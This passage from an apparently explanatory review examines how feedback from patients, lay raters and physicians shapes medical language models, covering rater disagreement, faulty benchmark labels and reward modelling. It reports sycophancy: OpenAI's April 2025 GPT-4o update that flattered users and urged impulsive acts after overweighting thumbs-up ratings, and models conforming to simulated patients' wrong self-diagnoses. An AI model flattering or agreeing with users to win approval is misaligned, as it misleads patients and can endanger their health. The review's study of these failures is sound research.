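| When errors show | Often at once | Usually at once | Sometimes months later, and to someone else |
| Can developers try a new model on users? | Routinely | Routinely | Usually only after other tests, with consent and ethical review |

Everyday feedback is easy to collect because users get something in return. Chiang and colleagues gave visitors to their site free access to more than 50 models, and by January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. LMArena (2025) later released 140,000 conversations from a 100-day period. At that rate, the site would take about 15 days to match the 21,102 choices made by ClinAlign's physicians.

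Paid lay feedback can cost far more in total than expert feedback. LMSYS (2023), the group that started Chatbot Arena, cited an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. That is more than 500 times the cost of ClinAlign's physicians, although their pay of $24 an hour would be too low to recruit doctors in many countries. The number of qualified people with time to give expert feedback limits it more than cost does.

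Everyday raters usually answer loosely defined questions. Chiang and colleagues chose simple comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading standard. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote an influential study of RLHF whose researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" "as they see fit". This may be good enough if "harmful" means insulting, but a rater who doesn't know that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin has no reason to mark a friendly recommendation of ibuprofen to a warfarin patient as harmful.

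In everyday uses, developers can also learn by releasing a model to some people and watching what happens. Scale AI, which supplies training data, interrupts live chats to ask users to compare two replies. According to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, the user sees the current model's reply beside a rival's and chooses the left, the right, "both good" or "both bad". LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of models before their public release. Because a wrong dose can't be undone, medical developers rely more on written cases, volunteers and simulated patients.

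### Can lay readers tell when medical advice is wrong?

The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that users miss too many errors in health answers for their approval to be a good training signal.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to patients. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the team classed 44% as low-accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay participants judged a mixture of answers without knowing their source. They imagined being the patient and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted each answer and how likely they were to follow its advice.

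| Source of the answer | Called it valid | Trust | Would follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers did at least as well as the doctors' answers on all three measures, though the differences between the two were not statistically significant. Readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may explain part of the result. If a developer turned these ratings into preference pairs, the inaccurate answer would often beat the doctor's. But "low accuracy" doesn't always mean dangerous, because an answer could fall into that group when most physicians marked it "maybe" rather than wrong. GPT-3 is also very old, and a newer model would make fewer of these errors.

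The physicians in the study had their own bias. Those who knew which answers came from GPT-3 rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know saw no significant difference. Expert raters therefore also need to be blinded to the source of each answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians' scores clearly separated the models, while the lay raters rated all three about equally. The comparison is limited because the physicians scored accuracy and potential harm, while the lay raters scored trust, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. The models may have been equally easy to understand.

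The best counter-evidence comes from *But it sounded confident*, in which Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust, and inaccurate advice lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale. Whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative made little difference. On average, lay feedback of this kind would move a model toward accurate advice.

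But the participants' success varied with the problem. Only 11% accepted the inaccurate advice about heartburn, while 27% accepted it for chest pain and 36% for a headache with disturbed vision, both of which can be emergencies. Each problem had only one inaccurate reply, so the difference may come from the wording rather than the danger. The researchers also judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review. Still, training a reward model on such votes would give it the weakest signal against two of the errors most likely to kill someone.

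People also struggle to pick out the good parts of a reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK made-up medical scenarios and assigned most of them a chatbot to consult. The share of correct conditions was 34.0% among those the chatbots suggested and 38.7% among those participants listed afterwards, so participants barely improved on the chatbots' suggestions.

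In one case, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person saw only the reply they received, and may well have found it kind and practical. A thumbs-up from that person would have been sincere, but training on it would have made the chatbot more likely to give the same advice again.

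### Patients who already have a diagnosis in mind

Many patients arrive with a theory about what is wrong. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested how this affects a chatbot's answers. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient in 1,273 cases from a medical exam, each with four possible answers. In the ordinary version, the simulated patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest. The chatbot chose an answer after three rounds of conversation.

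All six models did worse with biased patients, by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than random guessing. Telling the models to watch for bias helped little. Results improved much more when a separate reasoning model read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis.

The fall in accuracy is the stronger evidence that the models were conforming to the patient's belief, since the facts of the case stayed the same. Zuo and colleagues also take it as a sign of conforming that more than a third of the errors matched that belief. This is weak evidence on its own, because with three wrong answers to choose from, random errors would match the belief a third of the time.

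It is uncertain how far this applies to real patients, because the models are old and the simulated patients held their beliefs unusually firmly. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the results only weakly predicted what real people did.

The simulation did not involve any training, but it suggests how user approval could make the problem worse. Suppose the man with chest pain is sure he has indigestion. One reply agrees with him and recommends an antacid, while another tells him to call an ambulance. He may well prefer the first, because it is reassuring and tells him he was right. If enough people vote that way, training on their votes will teach the model to agree with patients even more readily. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

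### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its general chatbot, ChatGPT. The update put too much weight on user approval, so the new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several rewards, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

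A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If $w$ is the share of the total that comes from users' ratings, the scores are

$$\text{honest} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w.$$

The flattering reply wins once $w$ passes one-third. A developer can therefore reward flattery without meaning to, by adding a sensible-looking signal and giving it slightly too much weight. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, and it made several other changes in the same update, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause.

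The company's tests also failed to stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new model seemed to like it. This test was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the model had just learned to win. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision.

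An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. That is an even bigger problem in medicine, where a person may need weeks to discover that stopping a drug was a mistake, and by then is unlikely to go back and change the rating. OpenAI noticed its error within days because the flattery was obvious to many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, but a slight tendency to reassure people with chest pain would be much harder to notice.

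After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat it as a reason to block a release, even when users' ratings are good. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The company kept using thumbs ratings, which are still informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. For medical answers, complaints may likewise be more useful than praise, because patients can tell when a reply is confusing or ignores part of their question but may be satisfied with one that contains an error they didn't notice.

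### What patients can judge better than doctors

Developers should still collect feedback from patients, who know whether they understood an answer, whether they could follow the advice and whether it treated them with respect. Doctors can only guess at these things, and their training makes it harder for them to notice jargon. For example, a physician might approve "Seek emergent evaluation for possible acute coronary syndrome" for the man with chest pain. The advice is correct, but the man may not realise that it means "call an ambulance, you could be having a heart attack".

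The evidence is strongest for clarity. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to understand. Physicians' ratings alone would have hidden that problem. In the HealthTap experiment, readers rated the doctors' answers 3.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding and GPT-3's accurate answers 4.58. Patients can also tell clarity from correctness to some extent. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a single-centre survey, patients rated chatbots' answers higher for clarity than for medical accuracy.

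The case for asking patients about burden and respect rests more on common sense than on experiments. A plan to measure blood pressure four times a day may look thorough to a doctor but be impossible for someone who works nights. Respect is harder to judge from a single reply. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder-centric participation in large language models enhanced health systems*, describe tests in which models sometimes left out pain treatment for Black patients but included it for White patients with identical cases. A patient might notice a cold tone but couldn't know that someone else had received better advice, so finding that kind of unfairness requires comparing replies across many patients.

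Patients have had little say so far. Wang, Yan and colleagues cite a review of 1,721 passages about clinical AI, in which physicians supplied 70% of the viewpoints and patients 11.4%.

Watching patients use a model can also expose failures that experts would miss if they only read its answers to full medical scenarios. When Bean and colleagues gave the full scenarios directly to chatbots, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than a control group who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. In more than half of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details.

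Developers can use both kinds of feedback if they ask each group about what it can judge and don't let a friendly tone make up for dangerous advice. One way is to have clinicians rule out unsafe answers, then use patients' ratings to choose among the rest. For the man with chest pain, every remaining answer would tell him to call an ambulance, and patients would help decide which wording persuades him to call.

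## What should be done when the experts disagree?

The right response depends on why the experts disagree. Developers can supply information that the raters lacked, but if the raters hold different views of good care, somebody has to choose between those views or find a way to train on both. Two studies seem to point to opposite causes. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, traced disagreement among psychiatrists to their clinical philosophies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that disagreement depended little on which physician was grading.

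### Measuring agreement

Suppose two physicians each mark the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe. They both call 85 safe and 5 unsafe, and split on the other 10, five each way. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds good. But each calls 90 answers safe, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Correcting for chance gives a much lower kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

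Kappa is the more honest figure here. At least one physician called 15 answers unsafe, and the two agreed on only five of those.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which divides the variance in the ratings by its source:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}.$$

The three terms measure differences between answers, differences in how strict the raters are, and everything else, including random error. Suppose physician A scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and physician B scores the same answers 1, 2 and 3. The variance between answers is 1 and the variance between raters is 2, so the ICC is 1/3. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

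Yet A and B rank the answers identically, so they would agree on every preference pair a developer made from their scores. A low ICC may therefore mean only that one rater is stricter, which does little harm to training on comparisons but a lot to training on scores. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, but can handle scales and more than two raters. A difference in strictness lowers it even more than it lowers the ICC. If each step on the scale counts equally, alpha for A and B is exactly 0, the level expected by chance.

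### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. They had practised together for 90 minutes and didn't know which model had written each answer.

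The ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries", meaning how clear an answer was about the limits of an AI, to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises these figures to 0.223 and 0.556. By the standard formula, a developer would need to average scores from about nine similar psychiatrists per answer to reach an overall ICC of 0.75, and from 32 to reach 0.75 for boundaries.

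Disagreement was especially high on topics where errors could be fatal. The average deviation was 0.598 points for answers about suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested topics, although the deviation was slightly higher for hallucinations, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale. It is stronger evidence that experts don't agree more when the stakes are high than that they disagree more.

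In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. The first checked before anything else whether an answer could hurt someone, and passed most answers that couldn't. The second cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. The third looked for cultural context and wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI, not a professional. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that the first had given a 4.

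Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance. Alpha can fall below zero simply because some raters are consistently much stricter than others, so this result doesn't mean the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders. The ICC was still slightly positive.

The interviews are good evidence that the disagreement over boundaries was principled. The evidence for the wider claim about three philosophies is weaker, because each philosophy belongs to one person and can't be separated from that person's habits. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scales, since its methods section describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but its results section treats a high harm score as more harm. It is therefore unclear whether the third psychiatrist, who gave the highest scores for both harm factors, saw the most danger in the answers or the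 least. Jafari and colleagues present the study as an existence proof that needs repeating with other panels.

### 186 physicians and a yes-or-no question

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians had made for HealthBench about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation.

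The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the yes-or-no labels, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying physicians, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% overstates disagreement because the statistical model had no separate term for the quality of each answer, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad answers that both raters recognized. The split rate gives a better estimate. If two raters differ on about 22% of cases, disagreement contributes half of that, 0.11, to a total variance of 0.18, so roughly 60% of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case.

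Physicians had earlier agreed on separate labels for the kind of uncertainty in each conversation. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. They split on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty.

It seems odd that real medical uncertainty made no difference, but perhaps physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should admit it. When a conversation leaves out the patient's age or other illnesses, though, each rater has to imagine a patient, and they may imagine different ones. One psychiatrist in the other study described this problem. Still, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has some other cause.

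### Why borderline answers split raters

Some disagreement needs no explanation beyond arithmetic. Suppose all physicians share one standard but apply it with some random error, so that each has a probability $p$ of marking a criterion as met. The probability that two of them split is

$$P(\text{split}) = 2p(1-p).$$

If two experts judge an answer independently and each approves it with probability $p$, they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 9.5% for a clearly good answer with $p = 0.95$ and 50% for a borderline answer with $p = 0.5$, even though the experts agree about what good care is.

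Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on those in between. But they estimated an answer's quality from the same marks that showed whether the raters had split. With two raters, for example, a pass rate of one-half always means they disagreed. After the researchers corrected for most of this overlap, quality still predicted disagreement but explained only 3.0% of it.

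An even split can arise because physicians are guessing, or because half would always say yes and the other half would always say no. A single round of votes can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same physicians again could, because only those who were guessing would often change their answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines when preference data can reveal the reason for a disagreement, and considers repeated ratings and the option to abstain as extra information.

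Neither of the two main studies had anyone rate the same answer twice, so neither measured how consistent each rater was. Random inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, gave the same reading only 53% of the time.

### Can both studies be right?

Part of the conflict arises because the two papers use "ICC" for different things. For the psychiatrists, it is the share of variance due to the answers, so higher is better. In the other paper, the 2.4% is the share due to the physicians, so lower is better. A fairer comparison starts from HealthBench's overall pass rate of 77%. Chance agreement at that rate is about 65%, which puts kappa at roughly 0.36, not far above the psychiatrists' overall ICC of 0.27. Both groups disagreed a good deal, but the studies differ on whether the same people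 always took the same side.

The number of raters explains some of this. One unusually strict psychiatrist makes up a third of a panel of three, but would barely affect the overall result among 186 physicians. Jafari and colleagues had also chosen their panelists to differ in specialty and outlook.

The form of the question probably matters more. A five-point scale leaves room for raters to be strict or lenient. With a yes-or-no criterion, a difference in strictness shows only when an answer falls between the two raters' thresholds. Such a difference showed in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), where four AI judges all called the same 31 answers appropriate, but one clinician agreed on 84% of them and a stricter one on 74%.

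The 2.4% also measures only how strict each physician is across all criteria. The third psychiatrist scored 0.55 points below the first overall, but 1.69 points below on boundaries. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term that allowed each physician to be strict about some criteria and lenient about others, it accounted for about 8% of the total variance, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion. The physicians in HealthBench therefore do differ consistently, mostly on particular criteria.

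The remaining possible cause is psychiatry itself, which may well be harder to rate than general medicine, but clinicians can still agree on psychiatric ratings. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had licensed mental health clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, many of them with users at risk of suicide. Three of the six clinicians rated each conversation, and alpha was 0.77. They used a form with 30 narrow items, trained together beforehand and received feedback after each batch. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the same test, credits the form's narrower questions and fixed order with improving agreement.

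The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have shared an outlook. When they disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", so a good average can still include stark disagreements about individual answers.

General medicine has its own conflicts of values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas from many specialties, including organ transplants and intensive care. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. The physicians' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The team wrote the cases to set values against each other, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

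The evidence suggests that a rater's philosophy matters most when a question requires a value judgment, such as "Are the boundaries adequate?", rather than a factual check, such as "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?"

### What each remedy loses

Suppose three psychiatrists rate a chatbot's reply to a suicidal person as 1, 4 and 5.

| Remedy | What happens to the ratings | What it loses |
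|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The reply passes, two to one | The warning from the psychiatrist who gave it a 1 |
| Averaging | They become 3.33 | Any sign that the raters disagreed |
| Discussion to consensus | The raters settle on one score | Independent judgement |
| Supplying missing context | The raters score again with more information | Practice with the vague messages real users send |
| Training on the spread | All three stay in the data | A single answer to what the model should do |
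| Explicit policy | The raters apply a written rule | Reasonable views that the rule excludes |

Averaging produces a score that nobody chose. It also gives this reply the same score as one rated 3, 3 and 4, which no psychiatrist considered dangerous. A reward model trained on the averages would learn to treat the two replies as equally good.

A majority vote does little harm if the dissenting psychiatrist is merely strict, but it discards the most valuable of the three ratings if that psychiatrist noticed a danger the others missed. Voting also needs at least three raters, and 94.1% of HealthBench's cases had only two. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a more elaborate method with a similar weakness. It assumes that one true preference exists, estimates how reliable each rater is, and gives the unreliable ones less weight. This weighting makes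 sense for careless raters, but it would treat a principled minority as careless too.

Discussion works best when there is a correct answer to find. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) used debate to settle disputes while writing psychiatric questions, each with one right answer, on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring. They didn't seek consensus on how urgent a case was or how to document it, because competent psychiatrists may differ. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped their raters, because it could produce conformity and because agreeing on boundaries would have required someone to give up a defensible view. ClinAlign's audit, in which a second physician checked each rubric, carries some of the same risk.

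Supplying missing context has the most direct support of any remedy, although the HealthBench figures suggest it would prevent only a modest part of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas did not test it by adding the missing facts and asking physicians to mark again. If developers fill in every gap before training, the model also gets less practice at asking patients for missing facts. A criterion that rewards the model for asking the right question would avoid this.

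Sometimes the missing information is already available in earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that notes about earlier warning signs improved GPT‑5.5 Instant's safe-response performance by 39% in suicide and self-harm test cases that spanned several conversations. OpenAI tested the model, not raters, but clinicians who judge only the last message would lack the same information.

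### Training on the spread of opinion

Developers can train a model to predict the range of expert opinions instead of reducing them to one label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a research competition on learning from disagreement, distinguishes two ways to do this. A model can predict the share of raters who will choose each label, known as a soft label, or what each rater will say.

Soft labels need only a small change to the usual reward model. If a share $q$ of raters prefers answer 1, and $\Delta$ is its score minus the score of answer 2, the loss becomes

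$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

With a two-to-one vote, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 2/3$, which gives a score gap of about 0.69. Using the majority label instead sets $q$ to 1, which keeps widening the gap as if the vote had been unanimous. But a gap of 0.69 could reflect either a mild preference that all the experts share or strong preferences on which they disagree.

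Newer reward models are designed to keep that distinction. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts an average score and a spread, but a bell curve for ratings of 1, 4 and 5 would still peak at 3.33. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a whole distribution, which can have separate peaks, and reports that human ratings often form clusters or opposing groups.

Lamparth and colleagues deal with strictness directly. Eight experts scored each possible answer from 0 to 100, and the team converted the scores into preferences using a version of the Bradley–Terry model with two extra numbers for each rater $a$:

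$$P(i \succ j \mid a) = \sigma\big(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i - \beta_j)\big).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the shared score of option $i$. The slope $\alpha_a$ reflects how sharply the rater separates good options from bad ones, and the offset $\gamma_a$ allows for other habits, such as a tendency to favour few options. The result is a probability for each option instead of one correct answer. The team built this dataset to evaluate models and did not test whether training on such probabilities makes a model safer.

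The most direct training experiment on disagreement used lay raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate how toxic 1,761 chatbot replies were. They then trained seven models with direct preference optimization (DPO), using five ways of handling disagreement among the raters.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
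|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all agreed | −0.039 |

Averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping every rating, but majority voting did clearly worse. The benefit may therefore come more from keeping the strength of people's opinions than from keeping their disagreement. Using only the replies on which all raters agreed gave poor results, partly because the team had to discard the roughly 85% on which they disagreed. In a related test, five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. Yes-or-no questions may get raters to agree more, but they give the model less to learn from.

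*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a later study of detecting sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels made no clear difference to overall accuracy. They brought predictions closer to the raters' judgments on contested comments but made them worse on comments where the raters had been unanimous. That could be a bad trade in medicine. If every physician agrees that a man with chest pain needs an ambulance, a model shouldn't become less certain of that in order to represent a dispute about antidepressants more faithfully.

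None of these experiments trained a medical model on clinicians' disagreements. The closest health test is *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), which measured the share of relevant values that models mentioned when answering contested health questions. In all eight chat models tested, asking for a range of views covered more values than a specialised system of several models did. With ChatGPT, asking covered 32% of the values and the specialised system covered 18%. The models are old, and mentioning a view is easier than giving advice that respects it.

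Keeping the spread of ratings also just postpones the decision, because the chatbot still has to send one reply. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can still end up selecting a single target. A developer could have the model avoid the reply rated 1, 4 and 5, send it, or pass the conversation to a person. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review.

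### Settling the question by policy

Some disputes are about what a product should do, and the developer can settle them with a written rule. The test that Bentley and colleagues used has a rule for the issue that divided the psychiatrists most. A chatbot that never reminds the user that it is an AI gets the middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Clinicians who think this rule is too strict or too lenient can still apply it the same way as everyone else.

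OpenAI similarly uses written guides to desired behaviour in mental health conversations. It also made some general principles more explicit, including that ChatGPT should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies still disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, so written policy evidently leaves much to judgement.

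Raters can agree closely on how to apply a policy even if the policy is wrong. A bad policy can also affect more patients than a bad doctor, because everyone who uses the same chatbot gets much the same advice, whereas a patient who disagrees with one doctor's priorities can see another. Chandak and colleagues asked 12 language models about each of their dilemmas ten times, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases, even though physicians were often divided. Four of the models gave the patient's autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group, though the exact weights depend on how the researchers labelled the values in each case.

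Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging the experts' ratings is also a policy, even if developers never state it, and that no clinician has endorsed it. They want developers to publish how well their raters agreed on each factor and to say whose clinical views shaped the model. They also note that people other than clinicians have a stake in how disagreements are resolved. A strict rule on boundaries may protect users from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but it may also drive away people who have no other support.

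## What happens when the feedback is wrong or the model outperforms the expert?

Experts can agree and still be wrong. If three doctors read a drafted prescription and all overlook the same drug interaction, their ratings will match, and neither a majority vote nor a model of how their opinions vary can recover the missing warning. An error in a reference answer also goes undetected if nobody checks it. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder for a doctor to spot.

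### A benchmark with wrong answers

MedCalc-Bench, a widely used dataset, tests whether a language model can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. One example is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 to 15. The dataset has about 11,000 items covering 55 kinds of calculation, and a numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference label. AI models did much of the labelling. GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculations, GPT-4 picked the relevant facts out of the notes, and a program combined them.

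Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked these labels in three phases. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, reviewed each of the 1,047 test labels five times, along with the facts and formula behind it. The team flagged the 279 labels (26.6%) that were judged wrong in at least four reviews. A physician checked seven of the flagged labels and agreed with Gemini every time.

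Some of the errors were glaring. One label used a patient's haemoglobin level as the level of albumin, a different blood protein, which gave a physiologically impossible value. Another counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice and gave a score of 16, when the correct score was 12 and the maximum is 15. A third applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

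In the second phase, Gemini recalculated every score without access to the original label, looking up the formula and running code for the arithmetic. It gave consistent answers for 887 items. For 220 of these, the new value differed from the old one by more than 5%, and for another 66 Gemini classified the score as impossible to calculate from the notes. That makes 286 suspect labels, or 27.3% of the test set. The two phases gave similar totals, but this is only mildly reassuring because the same model did both and could have made the same mistakes twice.

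Physicians reviewed items only at the last step, where their time would be most useful. The team ranked the items by how far the old and new labels differed, then gave 50 high-disagreement items to three physicians, who calculated the scores without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 37 cases and the old ones in 10. These items were chosen for disagreement, so the figures don't describe the whole dataset. By the physicians' standard, Gemini's replacements were wrong in about a quarter of these cases, so the AI audit was much better at finding suspect labels than at correcting them. The three physicians also co-wrote the paper, and because only one reviewed each item, the study can't show how often a second would have disagreed.

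Some items had no single right answer. Several notes covered weeks of illness without making clear which day the score should describe. A correct label can also become wrong when guidelines change. To convert a daily methadone dose above 60 mg into an equivalent dose of morphine, older US guidance used a factor of 12, while current guidance uses 4.7. A 100 mg dose of methadone therefore converts to 1,200 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 470 mg under the current guidance.

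### Changing only the labels

To test how bad labels affect training, Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items. One copy was rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones, with everything else kept the same. The first copy reached 62.6% accuracy on the test items and the second reached 71.4%, a gap of 8.7 points before rounding.

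The experiment shows that labels alone can change what a model learns, but the gap probably overstates the improvement in medical accuracy. The team graded both copies against the new test labels, which came from the same Gemini process as the second copy's training labels. If Gemini made consistent errors, the second copy would have scored higher for reproducing them. The correct answer was "unknown" for 7.4% of the test items, and the original labels never rewarded that answer. Learning when to decline could therefore explain much of the gap. That skill would still be useful, because a model that declines to apply a high-blood-sugar formula to a patient with low blood sugar is safer than one that produces a number.

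Wrong labels also turned up in *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of questions about hospital records. One emergency physician audited 241 records, covering about 120 questions, and rated 44% of the reference answers fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. One common mistake was to read "history of" a disease as meaning the patient no longer had it. Faulty reference answers caused 63% of the automatic grader's wrongful rejections of model answers.

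### Why bad labels are easy to miss

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it picks the preferred answer in new pairs. This check can miss a lot of random error, which shrinks the score gap between two answers just as a split vote does. If raters pick the worse answer by mistake 10% of the time, the gap is about 2.2, and at 30% it is about 0.85. The better answer still scores higher in both cases, so the reward model can pick it just as often even though the signal is much weaker. A shared error is worse because it can reverse the sign of the gap. If nearly every doctor prefers an outdated dose, the reward model scores that dose higher, and recruiting more doctors only reinforces the error.

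In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of random errors by swapping labels in ordinary chat preferences. Swapping 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model and about 33% for a larger one. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the clearest winners. This matters in medicine because raters are probably most likely to err on close calls.

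Asking raters to explain their choices may not catch errors either. Wu had 50 online raters choose between chatbot replies and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The raters missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the reply they had just turned down. They were not clinicians, and doctors may remember a medical decision better. Still, a fluent justification is weak evidence that a label records what the rater thought.

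### When approval rewards persuasion

Training on approval can also make raters' errors more common. Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is

$$A = ct + (1-c)f.$$

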